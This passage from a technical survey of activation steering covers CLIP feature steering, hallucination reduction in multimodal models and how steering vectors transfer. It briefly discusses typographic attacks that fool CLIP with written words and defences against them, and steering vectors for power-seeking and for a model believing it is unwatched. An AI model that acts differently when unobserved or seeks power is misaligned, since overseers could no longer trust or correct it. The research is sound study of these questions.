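The extra term doesn't depend on the image. When CLIP classifies photos, the push favours the same class names whatever the photo shows. When CLIP ranks photos for one query, the push adds the same amount to every photo's score, so the order can change only because CLIP rescales the embeddings to length 1. A push that varies with the image can do more, but it can only use information that is already in the embedding.

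In a typical multimodal language model, an image encoder converts the image into tokens, which a language model processes along with the user's question. Steering the language model's activations can change how much it relies on the image, which details it uses and how long its answer is, but can't recover details that the encoder left out.

### Switching off features in CLIP's image encoder

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on every layer of a small CLIP image encoder. Each one describes a 768-number activation with 49,152 features. These descriptions are much less sparse than those of text, with typically 300 to 700 features active for an image patch and 20 to 50 for a token in GPT-2.

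To measure how precisely a feature steers the output, they set it to a fixed strength at every patch and compared the resulting image embedding with 5,000 words. They converted the similarities into probabilities and calculated

S = average over images of Σ (p′ − p)²

where p and p′ are a word's probabilities before and after steering, and the sum runs over all the words. If steering moves all the probability to one word that had almost none before, S is about 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over n such words, S is about 1/n. Joseph and colleagues call this score steerability, but it measures how concentrated the effect is and differs from the slope defined earlier.

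Near the end of the encoder, 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested scored above 0.1. About 100 moved all the probability to a single concept, such as "dragon". The steering strength was so high that raising it further changed nothing, so the score describes the effect of extreme steering. The score also doesn't measure whether the promoted concepts are related in meaning, so a feature that promoted only "carrot" and "organization" would score as well as one that promoted two words for the same animal.

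Steering with autoencoder features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering single entries of the activation reached about 50. But the researchers sampled a quarter of each, or roughly 12,000 features and only 192 entries, so single entries reached more words per direction tested. The autoencoder's advantage is that it offers many more directions to choose from.

Joseph and colleagues then used the features to remove unwanted influences. They set to zero the features that were more active on images with the influence than on images without it. CLIP had to tell men from women in CelebA without relying on blond hair, and waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds without relying on the background. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best layer. The worst group is the combination of class and influence that CLIP classifies least accurately.

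| Test | Overall, before | Overall, after | Worst group, before | Worst group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 92.8 | 93.6 | 77.8 | 81.1 |
| Waterbirds | 68.8 | 72.0 | 22.4 | 24.6 |

These gains are small and probably overstated, because they come from the best of twelve layers. CLIP's accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds was still far below the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers let accuracy in other groups fall by up to four points, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds.

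Suppression worked much better against misleading text in images. If someone writes "tiger" on a photo of something else, CLIP may classify the photo as a tiger. Joseph and colleagues added words to ImageNet photos, found 495 features associated with the writing, and switched them off at the last layer. The table compares this with Defense-Prefix, which puts a trained token before the class name in the caption.

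| Benchmark | No defence (%) | Features off (%) | Defense-Prefix (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 66 | 72 | 73 | 73 |
| PAINT | 63 | 67 | 66 | 67 |
| Materzyńska and colleagues' images | 54 | 79 | 83 | 88 |

Switching off these features lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. That test doesn't cover pictures in which the writing matters, such as road signs, where switching off the features could do more harm.

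### Amplifying what is distinctive about an image

Choosing features to suppress requires labelled images. Visual Sparse Steering, a method by Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, needs no labels because it strengthens whichever features are already active. It changes the summary token's activation a at the last layer in four steps:

1. Encode: subtract a learned centre b, which is close to the average activation, and compute the feature strengths f, keeping only the strongest few.
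2. Amplify: multiply f by a number γ greater than 1.
3. Decode: turn the increase into a vector, v = W_dec(γf) − W_dec f = (γ − 1)W_dec f.
4. Rescale: add λv to a, where λ is the steering strength, and restore the original length.

Since W_dec f is the autoencoder's attempt to reconstruct a − b, it equals (a − b) + e, where e is the reconstruction error. Writing α for λ(γ − 1), the activation before rescaling is

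a + λv = a + α(a − b) + αe

The method therefore pushes each image away from the average image, plus an error. If the reconstruction were perfect, the result would be (1 + α)a − αb, and nobody would need the autoencoder to compute it. Leaving aside CLIP's final normalisation and projection, a caption t would then score

(1 + α)(t·a) − α(t·b)

Suppose a photo of a tractor scores 0.26 for "lawn mower" and 0.25 for "tractor", while the average photo scores 0.20 for "lawn mower" and 0.17 for "tractor". With α = 1, the tractor photo's new scores are 0.32 and 0.33, so "tractor" now scores higher. The correction penalises class names that CLIP scores highly for photos in general. In the experiments, accuracy on tractors in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos, rose from 55% to 80%. Before the correction, the most common mistake was labelling them "lawn mower". Subtracting each class's average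 score might achieve much of this improvement without an autoencoder, but the main comparison doesn't include that simpler method.

The table gives accuracy in percent for the smaller of two CLIP models, using an autoencoder trained on unlabelled images from each dataset. CUB-200 contains photos of birds, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The last column gives the best of three methods that optimise the prompt for each test image.

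| Dataset | CLIP | Activation replaced by its reconstruction | Visual Sparse Steering | Best prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1 | 58.2 | 64.5 | 64.9 |
| CUB-200 | 51.8 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.6 | 36.3 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

Adding a vector works much better than using the reconstruction. Prompt optimisation matched or outperformed steering on all three datasets, but it requires repeated passes through the encoder, while steering adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

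Chatzoudis and colleagues also tested how much amplifying only useful features could improve accuracy. For each test image, they used another vision model, DINOv2, to retrieve 50 similar training images, then used CLIP's predictions to divide these into likely matches and non-matches. Using the difference between the two groups' features as a steering vector raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to 77.1%. Using the same groups without an autoencoder gave 77.2%. Much of this gain probably came from DINOv2's selection of similar images.

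### Vectors built from words alone

Many multimodal models are built from text-only language models. PaliGemma 2 is built on Gemma 2, and Idefics3 on Llama 3.1. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took vectors from the original language models and added them to the multimodal versions.

The first demonstration gave PaliGemma 2 a plain yellow-orange picture and added a "red" autoencoder feature from Gemma 2 to the image tokens. As the strength increased, the model's preferred answer changed to orange and then to red. This is decent evidence that words and image tokens share some directions for colour.

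To improve answers about images, they built vectors for concepts such as counting and spatial relations. For each concept they wrote 20 sentences and marked one word, as a forum post with the same title illustrates: "three" in "There are three apples" and "on" in "The cat is on the table". They turned these into vectors in three ways:

- Averaging the sparse autoencoder features that were most active on the marked words, after another language model had discarded irrelevant ones.
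- Taking the mean difference between the marked words and the other words in the same sentences.
- Training a linear probe to separate the two groups of words, after reducing the activations to ten dimensions.

They chose the layer and strength using several hundred questions from CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding, and kept them fixed for everything else. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after adding the mean difference. For CV-Bench, it covers steering of both image and text tokens.

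| Test | Task | PaliGemma2-3B | PaliGemma2-10B | Idefics3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | Spatial relations | 76.0 → 81.3 | 79.3 → 83.3 | 73.3 → 80.7 |
| CV-Bench | Counting | 59.3 → 62.0 | 63.3 → 63.3 | 59.3 → 60.7 |
| What'sUp-A | Spatial relations | 62.7 → 75.4 | 68.5 → 74.9 | 62.2 → 61.9 |
| What'sUp-B | Spatial relations | 60.6 → 60.3 | 81.8 → 82.1 | 52.0 → 63.4 |
| BLINK | Object location | 41.2 → 44.3 | 51.6 → 57.7 | 53.6 → 55.7 |
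| CLEVR | Counting | 52.4 → 67.1 | 70.7 → 80.4 | 59.8 → 94.0 |
| Super-CLEVR | Counting | 26.9 → 33.1 | 40.0 → 44.6 | 66.5 → 68.5 |

Each CV-Bench task had only 150 test questions, so the counting gains amount to at most four questions and could easily be chance. The gains on spatial relations are more convincing because all three models improved. On the five other datasets, the average gain was 7.6 points for the mean difference, 6.0 for autoencoder features and 3.9 for the probe. The best of 30 prompts gained only 1.0 point, whereas prompting often works better than steering in text-only models.

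A good part of that average comes from Idefics3's large gain on CLEVR, and without it the average falls to about 5.7 points. The unsteered model did worse on CLEVR, which shows simple computer-generated shapes, than on the harder Super-CLEVR. Something besides counting, perhaps the form of its answers, may have lowered its CLEVR score.

It isn't clear why these vectors help. A vector that separates "three" from "apples" represents something like "this is a number word", and it can't contain the number of objects in a new picture. It might make the model use count information it already has. But vectors for attributes and objects also improved PaliGemma2-3B's answers about spatial relations, so the effect may not be very specific to the concept. The main results don't include a comparison with random directions, which would help to settle this.

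### How a fixed vector can appear to prevent hallucination

Multimodal models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture, which researchers call object hallucination. The standard benchmark, CHAIR, uses photos from COCO. One of its scores, CHAIR_S, is the share of descriptions that mention at least one invented object. In another benchmark, POPE, the model answers questions about whether a particular object is present.

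*Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and Zou, 2024) introduced VTI, a method that uses the same vectors for every input. One set pushes the image encoder towards features that stay stable when the image is slightly corrupted. Another set pushes the language model towards accurate descriptions. In later tests on LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, VTI lowered CHAIR_S from 51.0% to 35.8%.

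The improvement can come with worse performance on other tasks. In *REVIS*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) implemented the language-model part of VTI. CHAIR_S fell from 14% to 9%, but the score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual reasoning, also fell, from 70.2 to 56.4.

Part of the improvement may also come from shorter descriptions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, found that stronger steering with VTI made descriptions progressively shorter. When they ran the steered and unsteered models on the same text, steering made the end-of-description marker a stronger candidate at every step. A longer description has more chances to include a mistake. If each mentioned object has a 5% chance of being invented, a description with ten objects has a 40% chance of containing at least one invention, while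 one with six objects has a 26% chance. Shorter descriptions would therefore improve CHAIR_S even if the model identified objects no more accurately.

Wu, Shi and colleagues steered a model so strongly along a direction for visual information that it repeated itself endlessly or produced nothing, which reduced its CHAIR hallucination score to zero. They attributed this collapse to an overlap between that direction and one for guessing without using the image. Making the first direction perpendicular to the second removed the overlap and prevented the collapse, though at very high strengths the model instead wrote things like "image.jpg".

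A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 40 volunteers look for errors in image descriptions, and built separate directions for obvious errors and for ones people tended to miss. The models judged whether descriptions were correct, answering "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". Removing the obvious-error direction from Qwen2.5-VL-3B cut the probability of a wrong answer on obvious errors by 32 points, but raised the probability of "Uncertain" by 26 points and of the correct answer by only 6. In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, a similar drop in wrong answers was matched almost entirely by a rise in correct ones. The interventions lowered scores on two general benchmarks by at most 2.2 points. Evidence for the separate directions is mixed, because at the selected strengths, the direction that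 worked better for a given model worked better on both kinds of error.

### Choosing the vector by question

One vector may also be too crude because different questions need different corrections. In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) grouped questions from two datasets into four clusters by meaning. Each cluster's vector is the mean difference in activations between correct and incorrect answers. For a new question, the method uses the vector from the most similar cluster. It adds a second vector, based on the difference between clean and noisy images, and applies both only to the attention heads with the largest differences.

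On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S fell from 51.0% to 30.8%, and accuracy on POPE's COCO questions rose from 81.4% to 86.8%. VTI reached 35.8% and 86.5% in the same comparison. The score on four parts of MME, a set of yes-or-no tests, rose from 565 to 660 out of 800. When the researchers merged the cluster vectors into one fixed vector, MME scores improved less, and QwenVL did worse on questions about position than it did with no steering.

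Choosing the cluster by question seems to help when the questions vary. But if every image in CHAIR comes with the same request for a description, the method picks the same cluster every time, so its advantage over VTI on that benchmark must come from other differences, such as the choice of attention heads.

### Changing the strength by token

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, kept one direction per layer but adjusted the steering strength for each token. When a model describes an image, the image strongly affects a few words, such as "dog" or "red", and hardly affects words such as "the". To find the direction, they compared activations at the 5% of tokens whose probability depended most on the image with those at the 5% that depended least. They then refined it using answers that people had corrected.

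The method predicts each token both with and without the image. The more the two predictions differ, the more strongly it steers, up to a maximum strength of 1.5. With the published settings, the strength is about 0.14 for a token with average dependence on the image and about 1.4 for one five standard deviations above average, unless a separate cap for confident predictions applies.

Their ablation is the best-controlled comparison of fixed and variable steering because both use the same refined directions. The last three columns come from AMBER, another test of image descriptions.

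| Model | Steering | POPE score | Mentioned objects that are invented (%) | Real objects covered (%) | Descriptions with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 85.1 | 12.0 | 50.3 | 36.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Fixed strength | 88.7 | 4.1 | 44.5 | 28.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Strength by token | 89.8 | 3.8 | 51.8 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 86.9 | 5.4 | 51.6 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Fixed strength | 87.0 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 20.0 |
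| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Strength by token | 87.3 | 3.8 | 51.2 | 16.7 |

With a fixed steering strength, both models invented fewer objects but also mentioned fewer real ones. Varying the strength across tokens brought the number of real objects mentioned back to near or above its original level and reduced hallucination further. This is fairly strong evidence that steering every token equally causes some of the drop in real objects mentioned.

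The method reduced the share of real objects that Qwen2.5-VL included in its descriptions of COCO photos from 86.7% to 83.9%. It also increased the time per token from 31 to 64 milliseconds, because it makes each prediction twice. All five benchmarks in the study measure hallucination, so they might not reveal a loss of general reasoning like the one Wu, Shi and colleagues found with VTI.

Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, steer the model only when its attention to the image weakens. Their method lowered CHAIR_S by 9.4 points while matching or improving performance on four general benchmarks. Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *From Suppression to Repair*, argue that the components associated with hallucination also carry useful information. Their method shifts the distribution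 of hallucinated activations to match that of accurate ones instead of removing these components, and it improved both caption quality and general performance.

### New images or only a new benchmark

Good results on a new benchmark don't necessarily mean that steering works on unfamiliar images. Gan and colleagues call their five extra datasets out of distribution because they didn't retune the layer or strength for them, although they used 25 to 50 examples from each to choose which tokens to steer. CLEVR's computer-generated scenes look different from ordinary photos, but its questions are also simpler, so we can't separate the effects of these two differences on the results.

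Yin and colleagues report gains on ScienceQA (52.8% to 62.3% for LLaVA-1.5) and on ViQuAE, which asks about named people, places and things (43.4% to 56.0%). These datasets mainly change the subject and the knowledge required, so they are weak tests of steering on unfamiliar images. CHAIR and much of POPE are also weak tests of this because they use everyday COCO photos. The misleading-writing benchmarks are better tests because Joseph and colleagues found their features using artificial text on ImageNet photos, then tested them on images that other groups had assembled.

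In the most direct test, Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one autoencoder on images from CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet, then used it to steer CLIP on six other datasets. They also tested a safeguard that turns steering off if the autoencoder reconstructs an image poorly. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the safeguard at one of its more permissive settings.

| Dataset | CLIP | Autoencoder trained on this dataset | General autoencoder | General autoencoder with safeguard | Images steered with safeguard |
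|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.9 | 27.7 | 18.6 | 24.9 | 0.1 |
| Food101 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 80.7 | 0.9 |
| Flower102 | 63.7 | 64.8 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 22.7 |
| Caltech101 | 78.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 78.8 | 23.8 |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.8 | 54.8 | 45.8 | 51.9 | 7.0 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.6 | 34.7 | 30.8 | 31.6 | 85.5 |

Steering raised accuracy on all six datasets when the autoencoder had trained on similar images, but the general autoencoder lowered it on three, including drops of about 6 points on Aircraft and SUN. The safeguard prevented nearly all of this harm, mostly by leaving images unsteered. With the safeguard, the average gain over plain CLIP was under 0.2 points, compared with 2.1 for the specialised autoencoders.

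Reconstruction error is also an imperfect guide to when steering will help. The safeguard blocked almost all steering on Food101, where steering helped slightly, and allowed most of it on EuroSAT, where steering didn't help. Although the general autoencoder had trained on CUB-200, a dataset of bird images, it reconstructed their activations worse than guessing the average activation would, and steering with it lowered accuracy on that dataset by 3 points.

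A cleaner test would change the style of the images but keep the same classes. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) does this for reading concepts. It trains classifiers on autoencoder features of ordinary ImageNet photos, then tests them on new photos, pencil sketches and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. The features remained useful across these changes, but the study didn't steer with them, and the results on Aircraft and SUN are a reason not to assume that steering would transfer as well.

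## Steering on inputs unlike the examples that built the direction

The general autoencoder helped CLIP on some kinds of photos and hurt it on others. A steering vector can also fail on inputs that closely resemble its own contrast pairs. Anyone testing transfer has to measure those failures first, or they may blame the new setting for errors that were just as common in the old one.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

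Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran the first large study of how the effect of steering varies from input to input. They steered the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B with mean-difference vectors, one for each of 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. Each dataset covers a different behaviour. A language model wrote most of the questions, and many quote a statement and ask the model being tested whether it would say it. For each dataset, they used 40% of the questions to build the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing.

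They measured a model's tendency towards a behaviour, which they call its propensity, by comparing the two possible answers:

m = logit of the answer that shows the behaviour − logit of the other answer

A logit is the score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores to probabilities. They measured m at seven steering strengths λ from −1.5 to 1.5, where a strength of 1 adds the whole mean difference, and fitted a straight line to the results. The steerability s is the slope of this line. When the strengths are symmetrical around zero, the best-fitting slope is

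s = [λ₁m(λ₁) + λ₂m(λ₂) + …] / [λ₁² + λ₂² + …]

Here is an invented example with two inputs and three strengths.

| | m at λ = −1 | m at λ = 0 | m at λ = 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Input B | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.75 |

Input B has a negative slope, so it is anti-steerable, even though the average slope is positive and steering seems to work. A negative slope doesn't necessarily change the answer. On input B, raising the strength from −1 to 1 lowers the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour from 88% to 73%, so it is still the most likely answer.

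Tan and colleagues found some inputs with negative slopes for every behaviour, and on several datasets almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. For some behaviours the slopes formed two clusters, one of them negative, which is hard to explain as random variation around one typical effect. They tried every layer again for the datasets where steering worked worst, and the original layer was still the best for almost all of them.

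The answer format explains part of the variation. The positive answer was (A) in half of the contrast pairs and (B) in the other half, so the effect of the letter should have cancelled out of the vector. Even so, the models were often easier to steer when the positive answer had a particular letter, or when it was "Yes" instead of "No". The letter that made steering easier differed between datasets. Suppose a vector's slope is 1.3 when the positive answer is (B) and −0.3 when it is (A). If the two letters are equally common, the average slope is 0.5, but the inputs form two clusters and half of them are anti-steerable. Balancing the contrast pairs doesn't prevent this, probably because the letter affects how later layers respond to the vector and not just what the vector contains. On some datasets, the letters and the "Yes" or "No" accounted for much of the variation between inputs, but on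 others most of it remained unexplained.

### New instructions around the same questions

To test transfer, Tan and colleagues kept the same questions but added an instruction to the prompt. For a behaviour they describe as the model believing that it is not being watched, the instruction was "You believe you are being watched by humans" or its opposite. They built some vectors with the ordinary prompt and tested them after a user instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They built others with a system message that encouraged the behaviour and tested them with a user instruction that discouraged it, or the reverse.

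A lower slope under the new prompt has two possible explanations. The vector may transfer badly, or the model may be harder to steer there with any vector. Relative steerability separates them by comparing the old vector with one built under the new prompt:

s_rel = (slope of the old vector under the new prompt) / (slope of the new vector under the new prompt)

If the old vector has a slope of 0.6 and the new one 0.8, the relative steerability is 0.75. The ratio means little when the new vector's slope is close to zero, so the researchers left out cases where that slope was below 0.25. They also gave the two vectors the same length, since a longer one would change the activations more.

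Across datasets and prompt changes, the rank correlation between steerability under the ordinary prompt and under the new ones was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. So a behaviour that steers well under the ordinary prompt usually steers well under the new ones. But the slopes were lower on average under the new prompts, especially in Qwen. The rank correlation doesn't capture this drop, because it would be 1 even if every slope fell by half. The same behaviours also tended to be steerable in both models, with a correlation of 0.77 under the ordinary prompt and 0.59 under the new ones. Steerability therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour and its dataset than on the model.

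Vectors transferred better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This relationship was fairly weak, with correlations of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen between the difference in behaviour and relative steerability. The difference in behaviour was more strongly correlated with the cosine between the vectors built under the two prompts, at −0.63 and −0.86. Tan and colleagues point out that this is a problem because people usually want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

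### New questions with free-text answers

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) changed much more than the instructions. They built vectors for nine traits, such as openness, political bias and power-seeking, from the same collection of multiple-choice questions. They then steered Llama 3 8B and 70B on 540 new questions that DeepSeek R1 had written to resemble real requests. Half asked for a choice between two options, and half were open-ended, such as one about whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis. Llama 3 70B rated every answer for the trait and for coherence.

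On held-out questions from the original collection, the vectors raised the share of answers that matched the trait at strengths up to about 2 in the smaller model and 6 in the larger one. At higher strengths the share fell, and above 10 the models produced gibberish. On the 540 new questions, steering made no obvious difference, and Hao and colleagues saw at most a faint upward trend between strengths of −2 and 2.

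This result is less conclusive than it seems. Each trait had only 30 questions of each type, and averaging over all nine traits could have hidden a few successes. The researchers multiplied the trait rating by the coherence rating, so a vector that strengthened a trait but made the text slightly less coherent could appear to have no effect. They also didn't check the judge's ratings against human ones. Still, a large and reliable effect would probably have been visible.

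To measure damage to general ability, they steered the models at a strength of 2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The table gives the change in score relative to the unsteered model, in percent.

| Contrast pairs behind the vector | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7 | −60.0 |
| 2 | −8.9 | −31.6 |
| 3 | −4.8 | −17.3 |
| 5 | +3.2 | −9.0 |
| 21 | +2.1 | −13.8 |
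| 55 | +3.2 | −7.4 |
| 89 | +3.7 | −8.4 |

A vector built from one pair of prompts does a great deal of damage, presumably because it also contains every other difference between the two prompts. Averaging over more pairs removes most of these differences. The small gains in the 8B model are odd, since steering towards a personality trait seems unlikely to have improved its knowledge. The larger model stayed more coherent but lost more on MMLU, so the results only partly support Hao and colleagues' conclusion that larger models resist damage better.

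They also measured the probability that the steered 8B model assigned to answers the unsteered model had written. Steering lowered this probability on almost all topics, which they interpret as harm. But any vector that changes an answer must make the original answer less probable, so this test can't distinguish damage from successful steering.

A single pair of prompts can produce a vector that works on other inputs, but it is hard to know whether it will without testing it. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector, for example, came from one pair, though a topic may be an easy target because a few related words count as success. Hao and colleagues tried a harder case, using a single pair of general descriptions, such as one about maximising control over decisions and one about deferring to humans. These vectors didn't transfer well to the multiple-choice questions, although they did shift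 answers in the intended direction in the 70B model.

### Why the two studies disagree

Tan and colleagues found fairly good transfer and Hao and colleagues found almost none, but they tested different things.

| | Tan and colleagues | Hao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | From the datasets behind the vectors, with an added instruction | New |
| Answers | (A) or (B) | Free text |
| Measure | Difference between two logits | Ratings by a language model |
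| Models | Llama-2-7B, Qwen-1.5-14B | Llama 3 8B and 70B |

The measure alone could make a vector look better in one study than in the other. If a vector raises the logit difference from −3 to −2 on every question, its slope is 1, but the probability of the positive answer only rises from 5% to 12%. The model's preferred answer stays the same, so a judge who reads it would see no effect. The measure can't be the whole explanation, because Hao and colleagues' vectors did change which answers the models chose on the original questions.

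These vectors probably tolerate an extra instruction but not a change of question and format together. Hao and colleagues changed both at once, so we can't tell which mattered more. Neither free text nor new questions are always an obstacle. Earlier work cited by Tan and colleagues found that effects on multiple-choice answers generally match effects on written ones, and Zou and colleagues built a truthfulness direction from science exams that also worked on TruthfulQA.

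The visible size of a change in the inputs also doesn't indicate how much harm it will do. The negation direction in CLIP seemed to keep working on generated pictures of very strange scenes, while adding the word "not" reversed some truth probes.

### Agreement among the contrast pairs

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the activations used to build a steering vector can predict, before steering, how often inputs for a given behaviour will move the wrong way. The experiments used Llama-2-7B and 36 of the multiple-choice datasets, with 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. At a strength of 1, about a third of all inputs moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets.

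Two properties of the contrast pairs predicted success. One is agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual differences dᵢ. The other is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the vector:

d′ = (distance between the two class averages) / √(average of the two class variances)

Behaviours with high agreement and high d′ had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

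A thesis by the same first author, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, shows how a steering vector weakens when the differences averaged to make it point in different directions. For example, the average of (1, 2) and (1, −2) is (1, 0), which is less than half as long as either. In the datasets that steered best, a typical difference was about twice as long as the vector, and in the worst it was more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset are equally long, their average cosine with the vector is the vector's length divided by theirs. This is about 0.5 for the best datasets and less than 0.25 for the worst, so even when steering works well, a typical difference points about 60 degrees away from the vector.

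In the thesis, Braun also asks whether some other direction separates the positive and negative activations for behaviours that steer badly. A linear classifier separated the two sets almost completely, even for these behaviours. However, Braun trained and evaluated it on the same 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 entries, so this isn't evidence that a better direction exists.

Collecting more examples won't necessarily help. For most datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. The wording of the examples also matters little on average. Braun and colleagues compared seven prompt types, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a prefilled answer letter. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 with one another, yet all seven worked about equally well on average. Datasets that steered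 well with one prompt type mostly did so with the others. The effects on individual inputs were far less consistent across prompt types, and for some types they were negatively correlated. An input can therefore be anti-steerable with one vector and respond normally to another for the same behaviour.

The comparison also shows that higher agreement doesn't always predict better steering. Adding an instruction to the examples made the differences agree much more, but the vectors didn't steer better, possibly because the same instruction adds the same difference to every pair. That raises agreement without necessarily making the differences related to the behaviour more alike. Researchers can still compare the agreement of two datasets written in the same format, but making the examples more uniform won't necessarily improve a vector.

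### The signal-to-noise ratio

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested such predictors on six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative ones)

Here μ is the mean difference, and the total variance is the sum of the variances of all the entries. In the earlier example with two-number activations, μ was (2, 0) and every variance was 1, so the ratio is 4 / (2 + 2) = 1. This ratio includes noise in every direction, whereas d′ includes only the noise along the steering vector.

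Over all models, datasets and layers, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for a little under 60% of the variation. For individual models the correlation was between 0.69 and 0.82. The overall correlation was still 0.74 after the researchers removed average differences between datasets, and also when they removed those between layers. Agreement among the pairs predicted steerability nearly as well. The number of dimensions that the differences occupy was a poor predictor, though one might expect it to matter if a behaviour is really several behaviours.

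They also made artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of a concept. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the mean difference and the true direction. This supports the explanation that steering works when the examples reveal the right direction. But they built a right direction into the artificial data, and a behaviour that steers badly may not have one.

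Part of the correlation with steerability may come from vector length. Unless the vectors have the same length, a strength of 1 moves the activations further when the mean difference is longer. That increases the slope, and the same length appears in the numerator of the ratio. Braun and colleagues' results suggest that length isn't the full explanation, because agreement also predicted how many inputs were anti-steerable, and lengthening a vector changes the size of a small effect but not its sign.

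Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steerability on held-out multiple-choice questions from the same datasets. A high ratio therefore suggests that a vector will work on familiar inputs, but nobody has yet shown that it predicts success on unfamiliar ones. A low ratio may be more useful in practice, since a vector that fails on familiar questions is unlikely to do better on unfamiliar ones.

### A few oversensitive directions

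Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, attribute much of the trouble to a small part of the vector. They chose a word that signals each behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and defined the loss L as minus the log probability that the steered model starts its answer with this word. Moving the steering vector a short distance δ along a unit direction changes the loss by approximately

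gδ + ½κδ²

where g is the slope of the loss and κ its curvature. Along a direction with high curvature, a slight change in the vector can have a large effect. Azizi and colleagues argue that the effect is also erratic, because it depends on how the later layers amplify the change for a particular input and not on the behaviour itself.

The researchers estimated the 15 directions with the highest curvature from 12 prompts and removed the steering vector's component along them. This component accounts for only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector still has a cosine of at least 0.97 with the original. Steering with the removed component alone moved 53% to 100% of inputs the wrong way across the 36 combinations of model, task and layer. In open-ended text, the cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25 conditions tested.

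The consistency is encouraging, though the 25 conditions come from only three models and three tasks, and the lowest result, 53%, is close to chance. The vectors came from just 20 pairs, far fewer than the 150 that Braun found necessary for a stable direction, so some of what the method removes could be noise that more pairs would have averaged out. Judged by the first word, the original vectors also pushed the wrong way at most layers on three of the four tasks, so either the vectors or this measure was poor. The experiment is worth repeating with a few hundred pairs.

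### The same method in another model

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested whether function vectors and task vectors, the two methods that Yanaka and Yamamoto applied to negation, work across models. They used up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and 11 simple tasks such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. They compared each model's accuracy when steered with no examples in the prompt to its accuracy when given five worked examples instead. The table gives the percentage of model and task combinations in which steering recovered more than a given share of the accuracy with examples.

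| Method | More than 50% | More than 75% | More than 90% | More than 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, standard settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

These figures are optimistic, because the researchers took the best result for each combination instead of choosing the settings on separate data. Even so, the best function vector recovered less than half of the accuracy in about a quarter of cases. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more. Training a model to follow instructions tended to make function vectors more effective and task vectors less so.

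One reason for the failures is that function vectors are built on the assumption that a few attention heads carry the task. In one Mistral model, the vector for naming capitals had no effect until the researchers combined the outputs of 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512 heads. Da Silva and colleagues checked whether differences in architecture, such as the number of layers or vocabulary size, explain which models respond, and found no clear pattern.

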